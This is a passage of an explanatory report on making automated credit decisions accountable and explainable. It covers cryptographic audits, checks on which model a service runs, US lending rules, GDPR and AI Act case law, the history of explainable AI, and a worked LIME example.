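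Another tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The bank commits cryptographically to its rule (A), an applicant's data (B) and the decision (C). It then proves that applying A to B gives C. Anyone can confirm that A is the same for all applicants without seeing the weights or another person's income. The bank could also prove that an applicant's score would have been the same if their gender had been reversed.

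Random choices need a further safeguard, because any result that a random process could have produced looks consistent with the rules. Suppose an official's cousin has a 1% chance of winning a lottery. If the official can secretly run the draw 300 times and choose which result to announce, the cousin's chance rises to 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A computer can do 300 draws almost instantly. Kroll and colleagues therefore want all random choices to come from one recorded seed that no interested party controls. Officials could produce the seed by rolling dice in public and combining the result with a number they had committed to earlier.

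One example is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which selects people for 50,000 residence visas a year. The State Department's software appeared to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. Programming errors and lax management led the department to announce incorrect results for the 2012 lottery. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and that suspicion could expose winners to reprisals as supposed collaborators with the US government. Publishing all the data would have revealed who had applied.

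Under the proposal, the department would commit to its program and the applications, use a public seed, and prove that the winners followed from all three. It could still add fake applicants and give any places they won to people it favoured. Kroll and colleagues say preventing this would take additional techniques, which researchers have developed for secure voting.

These methods help with secrecy and non-determinism, but not with opacity. The bank could prove that it had applied one network to everybody even if nobody knew what the network had learned. Kroll and colleagues also stress that applying a rule consistently doesn't make the rule good.

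The methods also require a fully reproducible system, with every outside influence on the result recorded as an input. For a language-model service, those inputs would include the effects of batching. The proof would have to cover roughly 100 billion multiplications per token for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some applications.

### Checking which model produced an output

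Customers of a hosted service often can't confirm which model answered them. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes borrowing the free software practice of reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets exactly the same program. Independent bodies would rerun or retrain openly released models and publish digital fingerprints of the results for others to check.

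An auditor who has the model's weights can rerun a request and compare the new answer with the original. If the set-up is deterministic, a single different token shows that something has changed. Ordinary services are not deterministic, so the provider can blame a difference on floating-point rounding.

A statistical test can get around that excuse. Suppose the service uses temperature 0, and the auditor runs its answer through the promised model, checking at each position whether the model would have chosen the same next token. Because the model always reads the service's own text, one mismatch doesn't cause others. If rounding produces mismatches at 1% of positions and a cheaper substitute model would produce them at 10% (both invented figures), a 500-token answer should contain about 5 mismatches from the right model and 50 from the substitute. A limit of 20 would separate the two reliably.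 An auditor can therefore detect a substitute without exact repeatability, although a slightly altered version of the right model might pass.

Outsiders can't run this test when the weights are secret. The monitoring in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* can't identify which closed model is running, and none of the providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined gave outsiders another way to check. A favourable audit is of little use to customers who can't tell whether they are using the model that passed.

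Verifying that a particular training process produced a set of weights is harder still. Hatta lists what an outsider would need: the code, the data, the training settings, the random numbers drawn, the software and the hardware. Chen and colleagues reproduced seven neural networks exactly by recording and replaying such details. Hatta accepts that doing this for a model with a trillion parameters would cost too much in 2026, and suggests starting with small models and letting outsiders rebuild only samples of a training run.

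### Is code still law?

Legal scholars use the phrase "code is law" for the idea that software can govern behaviour as legal rules do. For example, a website that won't accept an order without a phone number imposes the same rule on every customer. Cooper and colleagues argue that the idea depends on deterministic code and so doesn't fit machine learning.

Cooper and colleagues ask what would follow if machine-learning code were law. The law would then be non-deterministic too, because the same training code can produce models that treat the same person differently, and the models' fairness can vary from run to run. But the legal system regards contradictory results as faults. Its officials have to explain their decisions and face cross-examination, which over time helps to remove arbitrariness. Borrowing a phrase from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, Cooper and colleagues conclude that machine-learning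 "code is lawless", because it relies on randomness and has no comparable process.

Judges also disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. Cooper and colleagues accept this but say that the law remains largely predictable. The difference between courts and models is therefore one of degree, but Cooper and colleagues don't measure how much courts vary or compare that with the variation between models.

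The law also uses chance deliberately. A US statute prescribes the visa lottery, and Kroll and colleagues propose a way officials could account for how they ran every draw. Randomness is compatible with law and accountability if someone controls and records it. Cooper and colleagues themselves say that the variation caused by hardware and software, the least predictable kind, is not a necessary feature of machine learning.

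Another objection is that the variation in training comes before anyone applies the rule. Cooper and colleagues agree that once the bank has picked a model, each applicant's score is fixed. Courts apply the statute a parliament passed, even if it might have passed a different one had a few members missed the vote. Cooper and colleagues could reply that nobody at the bank can defend its choice of random seed the way legislators can defend their votes. This is a good reply, but it objects to missing reasons rather than to randomness.

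The argument is most convincing for a language-model service that gives the same person different answers at run time, with no record of the answers and nobody obliged to defend them. Cooper and colleagues advise looking at the spread of possible results for credit scores. If the bank had used a language-model service, a court could do the same by having the bank submit our applicant's file 373 times. If the service refused the loan 370 times, chance had little to do with the original refusal. If it refused about half the time, the bank could hardly claim to have applied a rule.

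## The legal demand for explanations

US lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, long before banks used neural networks. European applicants have relied mainly on data protection law, and the European Union's AI Act now adds further duties. Some of these laws require a bank to describe truthfully how its network used the applicant's data, while others require only reasons that the applicant can check and act on.

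### Specific reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, or to say how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which combines the rule with an official commentary, a bank normally has 30 days to answer a complete application and must name the principal reasons if it refuses. It can't just tell our applicant that 0.794 was too high, because failing to reach a qualifying score doesn't count as a specific reason.

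The reasons have to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal factor, the bank has to disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the bank doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. The commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

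This duty requires a truthful list of factors, not an account of the mechanism. Most researchers would call that a limited explanation, but it is useful to an applicant who reads "length of residence" and realises the bank has the wrong address on file.

Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons are the principal ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, both of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and report the largest shortfalls. The average can come from applicants who only just passed or from all applicants. With these invented figures, the choice changes the answer:

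| Factor | Our applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 35 |
| Share of credit limit used | 15 | 25 | 27 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 14 |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant falls furthest short on credit use (10 points, against 8 for income). Compared with everyone, the applicant falls furthest short on income (15 points, against 12 for credit use). A letter based on either comparison would be accurate and lawful, but the two letters would give the applicant different ideas about what to fix.

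Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as in a traditional scorecard. In a neural network the inputs interact, so the bank has to use a post-hoc method to divide the score among them. The commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of these two, but this similarity is hard to check for a network that doesn't score factors separately.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

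The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods was no defence. An endnote warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". Read strictly, the endnote would have stopped lenders from using some neural networks.

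In another circular, the CFPB (2023) considered whether lenders using AI could rely on the checklist in its sample forms when none of the listed reasons applied. Under Regulation B's existing commentary, ticking the closest available reason does not satisfy the rule.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), its acting director explained that the agency would now issue guidance only if it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. The agency claimed that much of the old guidance went beyond the statutes, but it did not object specifically to either circular on algorithms. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said that it would not prioritise action against companies that depart from the guidance in the meantime.

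Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy organisation, responded that the underlying laws still bind lenders and that applicants can still sue. They are right about the duty to give reasons, because the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires lenders to describe the factors they actually scored. A court could conclude from this alone that using an opaque model does not excuse a lender from that duty. The requirement to validate post-hoc explanations is less secure, because it appeared only in the circular's endnote. Applicants have also lost an agency that was likely to enforce either requirement.

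One report suggests that the CFPB has since changed course. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column for mortgage brokers and lenders, describes a "Circular 2026-03" with the same message as the 2022 circular. The two are so similar that the number may be a mistake, and the column alone does not establish that the guidance is back in force.

According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately affected a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The change weakens the argument from model multiplicity, discussed earlier, that a lender must choose a less discriminatory model when one serves equally well. It also makes the lender's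 true reasons more important, since an applicant who can't rely on a model's effects needs other evidence of discrimination.

States can impose duties of their own. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that Colorado's Department of Law had adopted AI rules whose definition of lending services includes loan servicing and debt collection, so the rules cover automated decisions about existing accounts. The department also specified when a company can decline a consumer's request for human review. Human review is a different remedy from explanation, because a loan officer with the full file and the authority to overrule the network can correct a bad loan refusal without learning how the network produced it.

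### Does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 13 lists the information organisations must give people when collecting data from them, and Article 14 does the same for data obtained elsewhere. Article 15 lets people ask for information about how their data is used. For the automated decisions covered by Article 22, all three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing for the person.

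Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

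That list does not mention explanations, but Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they don't create binding duties by themselves. This difference between the article and the recital started a long dispute.

Goodman and Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017) that the GDPR would in effect give people a right to have algorithmic decisions explained. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that someone could tell which features mattered most.

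Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in the same year with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a single decision. Organisations have to provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 before they make any decision, so it can only be general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they read it the same way. They also stressed that the legislators had put the explanation in a recital and left it out of Article 22. On this reading, a bank could send the same description of its system to everyone it refused.

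Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, objected that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it. At a minimum, it should help that person use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that general and specific explanations can be separated so clearly, because somebody who knows how a system works and which data went into it can deduce the result.

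That last point holds for a small decision tree, but not for an opaque network or a non-deterministic service. The argument about the word "meaningful" doesn't depend on the technology, and the EU's highest court later took a similar view.

### A credit score that counts as a decision

According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, first interpreted Article 22 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* reports that a consumer who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score asked the agency for information about the logic behind it and to erase the data. SCHUFA gave the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weighting as a trade secret. It also argued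 that the lender made the decision, since SCHUFA only supplied a number.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Michalsons, a law firm, quotes the condition that a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. If producing the score didn't count as a decision, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency could deny having made a decision and the lender, which did make one, would usually not know how the agency had calculated the score. The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permitted this kind of scoring.

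The judgment settled who may owe the applicant information, but not how good the information has to be. The judgment also matters for our bank, where an employee made the final decision. The facts differ because the bank runs the network itself, but the court's reasoning makes it hard to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the network recommends. If the employee actually weighs other evidence and often departs from the score, the decision is probably not "solely" automated. The applicant would then have a weaker claim to an explanation under the GDPR, even though the score was just as opaque.

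### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found that CK was not creditworthy enough. Yet *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that CK's credit score was good.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), D&B had told CK the score and that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient to show how D&B had arrived at the score.

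That ruling became final, but CK still had to get it enforced. Vienna's city council, the body responsible for enforcement, refused on the ground that D&B had done enough, although D&B had provided nothing new since the ruling. CK then sued in the Administrative Court of Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B owed. The expert's minimum list was demanding:

- the personal data that D&B had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
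- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check all this. The Vienna court thought that only this much disclosure would make it possible to verify what D&B said. It asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required so much, and how to deal with trade secrets and other people's data.

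The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. This goes against the narrow reading of Article 15 by Wachter and colleagues, because a general description of the system would not show how the company had used this person's data. The court found the right to an explanation in Article 15 itself, so the right no longer depends on the recital.

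The CJEU did not simply adopt the expert's list. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. According to datenrecht.ch, a website on data law, a detailed description of every step is also insufficient. For our bank, this rules out sending the applicant the network's weights, and probably a record of its arithmetic. Parts of the expert's list would not make sense for a neural network, which has no fixed value for each factor and no table of intervals.

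The court made a more practical suggestion, that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a risk value above 0.75. It could rerun the network without the applicant's most recent missed payment and get 0.71, then rerun it with the missed payment included and the income raised by 2,000 and get 0.77. Without looking inside the network, the bank could truthfully report that the missed payment made the difference and that the extra income alone would not have changed the decision.

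If the bank used a language-model service, it would have to repeat the test. Removing the missed payment might reduce the refusal rate from 90% to 20%, so the bank could honestly say in its letter only that approval would have been much more likely.

It isn't clear whether a few such comparisons are enough on their own. They accurately show the effects of the changes the bank tested, and an applicant can act on them. But "the procedure and principles actually applied" seems to require more than a list of alternative results, and the court presented the comparisons as one suitable way of being clear, without saying they were required or sufficient. This is the most demanding duty discussed so far, because the explanation has to be both true to the process and understandable to the person. A bank that uses a scorecard can meet that standard fairly easily. With a neural network, a bank can show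 which data went in and how selected changes affect the output, but it may not be able to state any principle the network applied.

The CJEU ruled that whether trade secrets limit disclosure must be decided case by case. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. Austria's rule that trade secrets normally override access is incompatible with the GDPR. A judge can therefore examine a formula that the applicant never sees, whereas in *Loomis* neither the defendant nor the judges saw how COMPAS weighed its factors.

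The CJEU only interprets the law, so the Vienna court still had to apply the answer to D&B. By then, more than five years had passed since the Austrian ruling in CK's favour. A right that takes this long to enforce is of little use to someone who just wants a phone contract, although later applicants benefit from the precedent.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This would make it easier for banks to automate refusals, but it would not in itself reduce what they have to explain under Article 15.

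### Logs, instructions and explanations in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act divides duties between the "deployer", which is our bank, and the "provider", which is the bank's supplier.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that the companies and authorities involved can spot risks and monitor how it operates. These logs help to establish what happened, but they need not include the reasons for a decision or everything an investigator would need to replay it.

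Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. That qualification seems to allow a network with no explanation method, provided the bank can still interpret the score correctly. Knowing that 0.794 means an estimated 79.4% chance of default, and that the estimate is unreliable for people under 25, would help the bank a lot without revealing how the network works. Article 13 gives the applicant no right to see the information the bank receives.

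Article 86 gives the applicant a right of their own. It applies when a deployer bases a decision about someone on output from nearly any type of system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of the main elements of the decision.

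Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it would cover a refusal by an employee who took the score seriously and also weighed other evidence. But while it requires the bank to explain the system's role in the decision, it doesn't clearly require the bank to explain how the network arrived at 0.794. The bank might reply that the network rated the applicant a high risk, that its staff normally refuse such applications, and that the main elements were a missed payment and high debts. This would be a usable account of the bank's decision, although it could hardly count as meaningful if it named the wrong elements.

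### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its preamble explains that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies needed to apply the rules. The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Articles 12 and 13 are in Section 2, so our bank's supplier does not have to comply with them yet.

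Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, and under the Act's original timetable it applied from 2 August 2026. An applicant could therefore argue that it already applies. The article refers to Annex III, which lists credit scoring, and a bank can describe the role of its network without waiting for technical standards.

The bank could answer that Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and that no system has that status yet because the rules that confer it are in Article 6, part of the postponed Section 1. Being listed in Annex III is not enough to make a system high-risk, because Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task.

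The bank has the better argument, because a right that depends on a classification is difficult to enforce before the classification applies. The bank would also have to explain its decision without the logs and instructions that Articles 12 and 13 are meant to guarantee. But the text does not explicitly delay Article 86, and a court could decide that the right already applies. Until December 2027, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

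Borrowers may not need Article 86, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit provides nearly the same one. Member states were due to apply that directive from 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a human review and for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. The consumer would still have this right if an employee took part in the refusal, because the processing only has to be involved in the assessment. People who lose a job or a university place because of an AI system's output have no such directive, so the date on which Article 86 takes effect matters much more to them.

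## Explainable AI: the research programme and its methods

A bank that owes our applicant an explanation needs a method for producing one. Laws on credit and data protection have created a market for such methods, but researchers began work on them in the 1970s because they expected doctors to reject a computer's advice unless they could see where it came from.

### From MYCIN to rule extraction

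MYCIN's developers wrote its medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. The program could list the rules behind a diagnosis and show a doctor which rule had led it to request a test result. These explanations were faithful because MYCIN displayed the same rules it ran.

MYCIN's explanations were less useful for judging whether a rule was sound. The program could display its rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but it did not record the reason, which is that the drug discolours developing teeth. When researchers turned MYCIN into a teaching program called GUIDON, they had to add rules so that it could explain the strategy behind a diagnosis. SOPHIE, an electronics tutoring program from the same period, used a numerical circuit simulator for its calculations and then explained the fault in everyday terms, an early case of post-hoc explanation.

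A trained network does not contain explicit rules, so in the 1990s researchers tried to extract some. One approach was to examine each unit. Suppose a unit receives three yes-or-no facts about a borrower, with a weight of 3 for a missed payment, 2 for high debt and 2 for a new job, and becomes active when the total reaches 4. Any two facts are enough to reach 4 but one is not, so the unit follows the rule "at least two of these three". A person can work that out in a minute, but a unit with 40 such inputs has far too many combinations to check. Units in later layers are also hard to interpret because their inputs come from other units and have no plain meaning.

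The other approach used only the network's inputs and outputs. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's program Trepan, from the mid-1990s, ran a trained network on many real and invented cases and built a decision tree that imitated its answers. People could read the tree if it stayed small. But the tree was a separate model, so if it matched the network in 95% of cases, in the other 5% it showed reasons for a decision the network had not made.

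### DARPA's XAI programme

Interest revived when networks became good enough for governments to want to use them. In Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, Jason Matheny, then director of the research agency that serves US intelligence services, described offering analysts a model that could forecast weapons tests and disease outbreaks. The analysts were enthusiastic, provided they could explain its forecasts to someone like the secretary of defense.

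In May 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began a four-year programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI). Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that an explainable system should be able to give a user its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future, which is a broader aim than explaining single decisions. DARPA's intended users were an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue and an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. Neither resembles our applicant, who didn't choose the system and can't stop using it.

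The programme's starting point was a supposed trade-off, in which the most accurate kinds of model are the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate it with a graph that has deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. They label the graph "notional", so it records an assumption and not a measurement, and other researchers dispute it. DARPA funded three strategies for getting more explainability without losing much accuracy:

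- Deep explanation changes a neural network, or adds a second one, so that it learns features people can recognise or generates explanations along with its answers.
- Interpretable models replace the network with something more structured, such as a list of rules with probabilities attached.
- Model induction treats the network as a black box and infers a simpler model from its behaviour, much as Trepan had done.

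Of the eleven teams that built systems, five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems and three on both. A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual units in an image network with concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had both. Charles River Analytics ran experiments that added a concept to the input or removed one, and built a causal model of the effect. Researchers at Rutgers University had their system pick the training examples that would best teach a user why it had made a decision.

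Alan Fern, who led the Oregon State University team, told Scientific American that the teams did not simply record everything a network did because a trace of every unit, though an accurate explanation, would be "completely uninterpretable to a human". Fern's team trained a second network to find which activity in the first mattered most to a decision. People then had to work out what that activity meant and describe it.

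A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. In its model, a user may be satisfied with an explanation without having learned anything correct about the system, and may understand the system without doing the job any better. Gunning and Aha therefore list separate measures for explanation quality, user satisfaction, the user's ability to predict the system, task performance, and whether the user trusts the system when it deserves trust.

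The US Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluations. The plan compared people who used a system with all, some or none of its explanations switched on. A further group used a leading system that offered no explanations. This is a good design because a new system might help people merely by being more accurate, and testing it with and without explanations separates that benefit from the effect of the explanations.

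DARPA's programme manager reported at the programme's close that about 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies by July 2021 (Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*). Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, and the rest took part alone. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only on tasks difficult enough for people to need help, and were most useful when the system was wrong. The effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse.

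The preference for explanations is weak evidence of their value, since people may like an explanation that misleads them. The finding about errors is more important, because a bank employee needs help most when the network is about to refuse someone who would repay. However, Turek gives no effect sizes for these findings, and the report cited for them dates from May 2019 and covers only the first phase.

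Some of the programme's clearest successes helped developers rather than people affected by decisions. Guided Zoom compared the evidence behind a network's classification with the evidence the network had used in training, and corrected the classification if the two didn't match. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. In another project, a person using an explanation tool was better than the automated systems of September 2020 at detecting networks that someone had sabotaged during training.

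A study with radiologists had a more ambiguous result. The system explained its diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing similar past scans, and the radiologists became better at predicting the system's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. They had evidently learned something about the system, but being able to predict its diagnoses does not ensure that a doctor will recognise the wrong ones.

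### NIST's four principles

DARPA's teams had no agreed standard for a good explanation. In September 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021). The four principles, which might lead to such a standard, are explanation, meaningful, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits.

The explanation principle requires only that a system supply some evidence or reasons, and sets no standard for their quality. If the bank sent our applicant a page of the network's weights, that would satisfy this principle but not the meaningful principle, which requires the intended recipient to understand the explanation. A letter blaming the refusal on a missed payment would be easy to understand. But if the network had in fact responded to the applicant's address, the letter would fail on explanation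 accuracy, which is NIST's term for what most researchers call faithfulness.

Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. They also accept that the requirements conflict, because a short explanation leaves out detail and a complete one may be too technical for its reader. They compare this to a neuroscientist who describes the same finding differently to a colleague, a student and a parent. That flexibility is sensible, but it gives a bank, for example, wide discretion over which details to leave out when it explains a decision to an applicant.

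Under the knowledge limits principle, a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its answer. A program that identifies birds should report that it can't find one when given a picture of an apple. If the bank's network was trained only on data about salaried people, it should decline to score someone who is self-employed. This is good advice, but it isn't really about explanation, since a system can refuse to answer without giving reasons.

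Phillips and colleagues present the four non-binding principles as a guide for future work on measurement, and say that not every AI system needs to explain itself. In 2021, researchers already had standard ways to measure the accuracy of decisions but were still developing ways to measure the accuracy of explanations.

### New government programmes since 2025

The next large public effort grew out of concern about language models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the US government stated that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and concluded that this makes AI hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence. It called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control, and robustness against attack. Its reasons were military, and the plan's section on the programme does not discuss explanations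 for people affected by a decision.

DARPA and the National Science Foundation set up the programme with a NIST centre that evaluates AI models. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists five research challenges under interpretability, based partly on a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies. The list shows how far the goals have moved since 2017:

- find which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions, and predict how they will behave under stress
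- trace a failure that emerges only after many steps, without access to the model's internals
- generate explanations automatically for different users, and keep checking that they are true
- reconstruct why an agent set its goals, made its plans and used its tools as it did
- evaluate AI systems whose scientific work exceeds human expertise.

DARPA criticises many existing methods for showing only that a feature mattered. This criticism fairly describes most tools a bank could buy today. DARPA also warns that automation could produce fluent but unfaithful explanations that lead people to trust a system too much. The last challenge is more about checking results than explaining them, and could be met even if the systems remained opaque.

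In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. Projects will last 12 months, and the first round capped each budget at $1.5 million, excluding computing. Universities can apply again about every six months. Short projects suit a field that changes quickly, but a year is a short time to develop a causal science of models with trillions of weights.

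Britain also funds this research. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round of the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Interpretability is only one of its subjects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. DARPA has meanwhile returned to the older idea of rule-based reasoning. Its CLARA programme, described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, aims to combine such reasoning with predictive models for uses such as medical decisions, the field in which MYCIN began.

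### Four methods and one small model

The methods that banks and researchers use most are older than these programmes. The following four all produce post-hoc explanations, but of different things.

| Method | Question it answers | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which simple formula best imitates the network for applications like this one? | The ability to run the network on altered applications |
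| Shapley values (SHAP) | How much of the gap between this score and a reference score belongs to each input? | The same, and usually data about other applicants |
| Gradient methods | How strongly does the score respond to each input, here or on the way from a reference case? | The network's internal calculations |
| Counterfactual explanations | What is the smallest change that would lead to approval? | The ability to run the network, and a list of changes that are possible |

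It is easier to compare them on a formula that we can check by hand. Suppose the bank's network uses only two facts, and that a typical borrower has an income of 50,000 and debts of 4,000. Our applicant has an income of 20,000 and debts of 20,000. Let *a* measure how far someone's income has fallen from the typical figure towards our applicant's, and *b* how far their debts have risen:

a = (50,000 − income) / 30,000

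b = (debts − 4,000) / 16,000

Both are 0 for the typical borrower and 1 for our applicant. The network's risk value is

f(a, b) = 0.20 + 0.20a + 0.10b + 0.30ab

This gives 0.20 for the typical borrower and 0.80 for our applicant, close to the real network's 0.794. It gives 0.40 for the applicant's income with typical debts, and 0.30 for the applicant's debts with a typical income. The last term is an interaction, because debt is more dangerous for someone who earns little. The methods differ mainly in how they handle that term.

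### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in 2016. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the application.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more it resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the scores, so that errors on the heavily weighted copies count most. Its coefficients are the explanation.

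In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the network's score for it, and D(z) is its distance from the original. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps the explanation to a few inputs. The user sets σ, which determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

For our applicant, each copy either keeps a fact or replaces it with the typical value. Suppose the weight halves with every replacement:

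| Copy | Network's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts kept | 0.80 | 1 |
| Only income kept | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Only debts kept | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Neither kept | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The linear model that fits these best is 0.07 + 0.40a + 0.30b. LIME would therefore report that the applicant's income adds 0.40 to the risk and the debts add 0.30. The linear model has no term for the interaction, so it gives the applicant 0.77 instead of the network's 0.80.

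The answer depends on what counts as "near". If all four copies had equal weight, the coefficients would be 0.35 and 0.25. If the weights fell much faster with distance, the coefficients would approach 0.50 and 0.40. Nothing in the network makes one setting correct. Income has the larger coefficient every time in this example, but that isn't guaranteed. In the six-weight network, raising x1 increases the output for some inputs and reduces it for others, so in a wide neighbourhood the two effects can cancel.

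The user also chooses how to alter a case. For a photograph, LIME typically covers patches of the image, and for a text it deletes words. A sentence with half its words missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response may reveal little about how it treats normal sentences.

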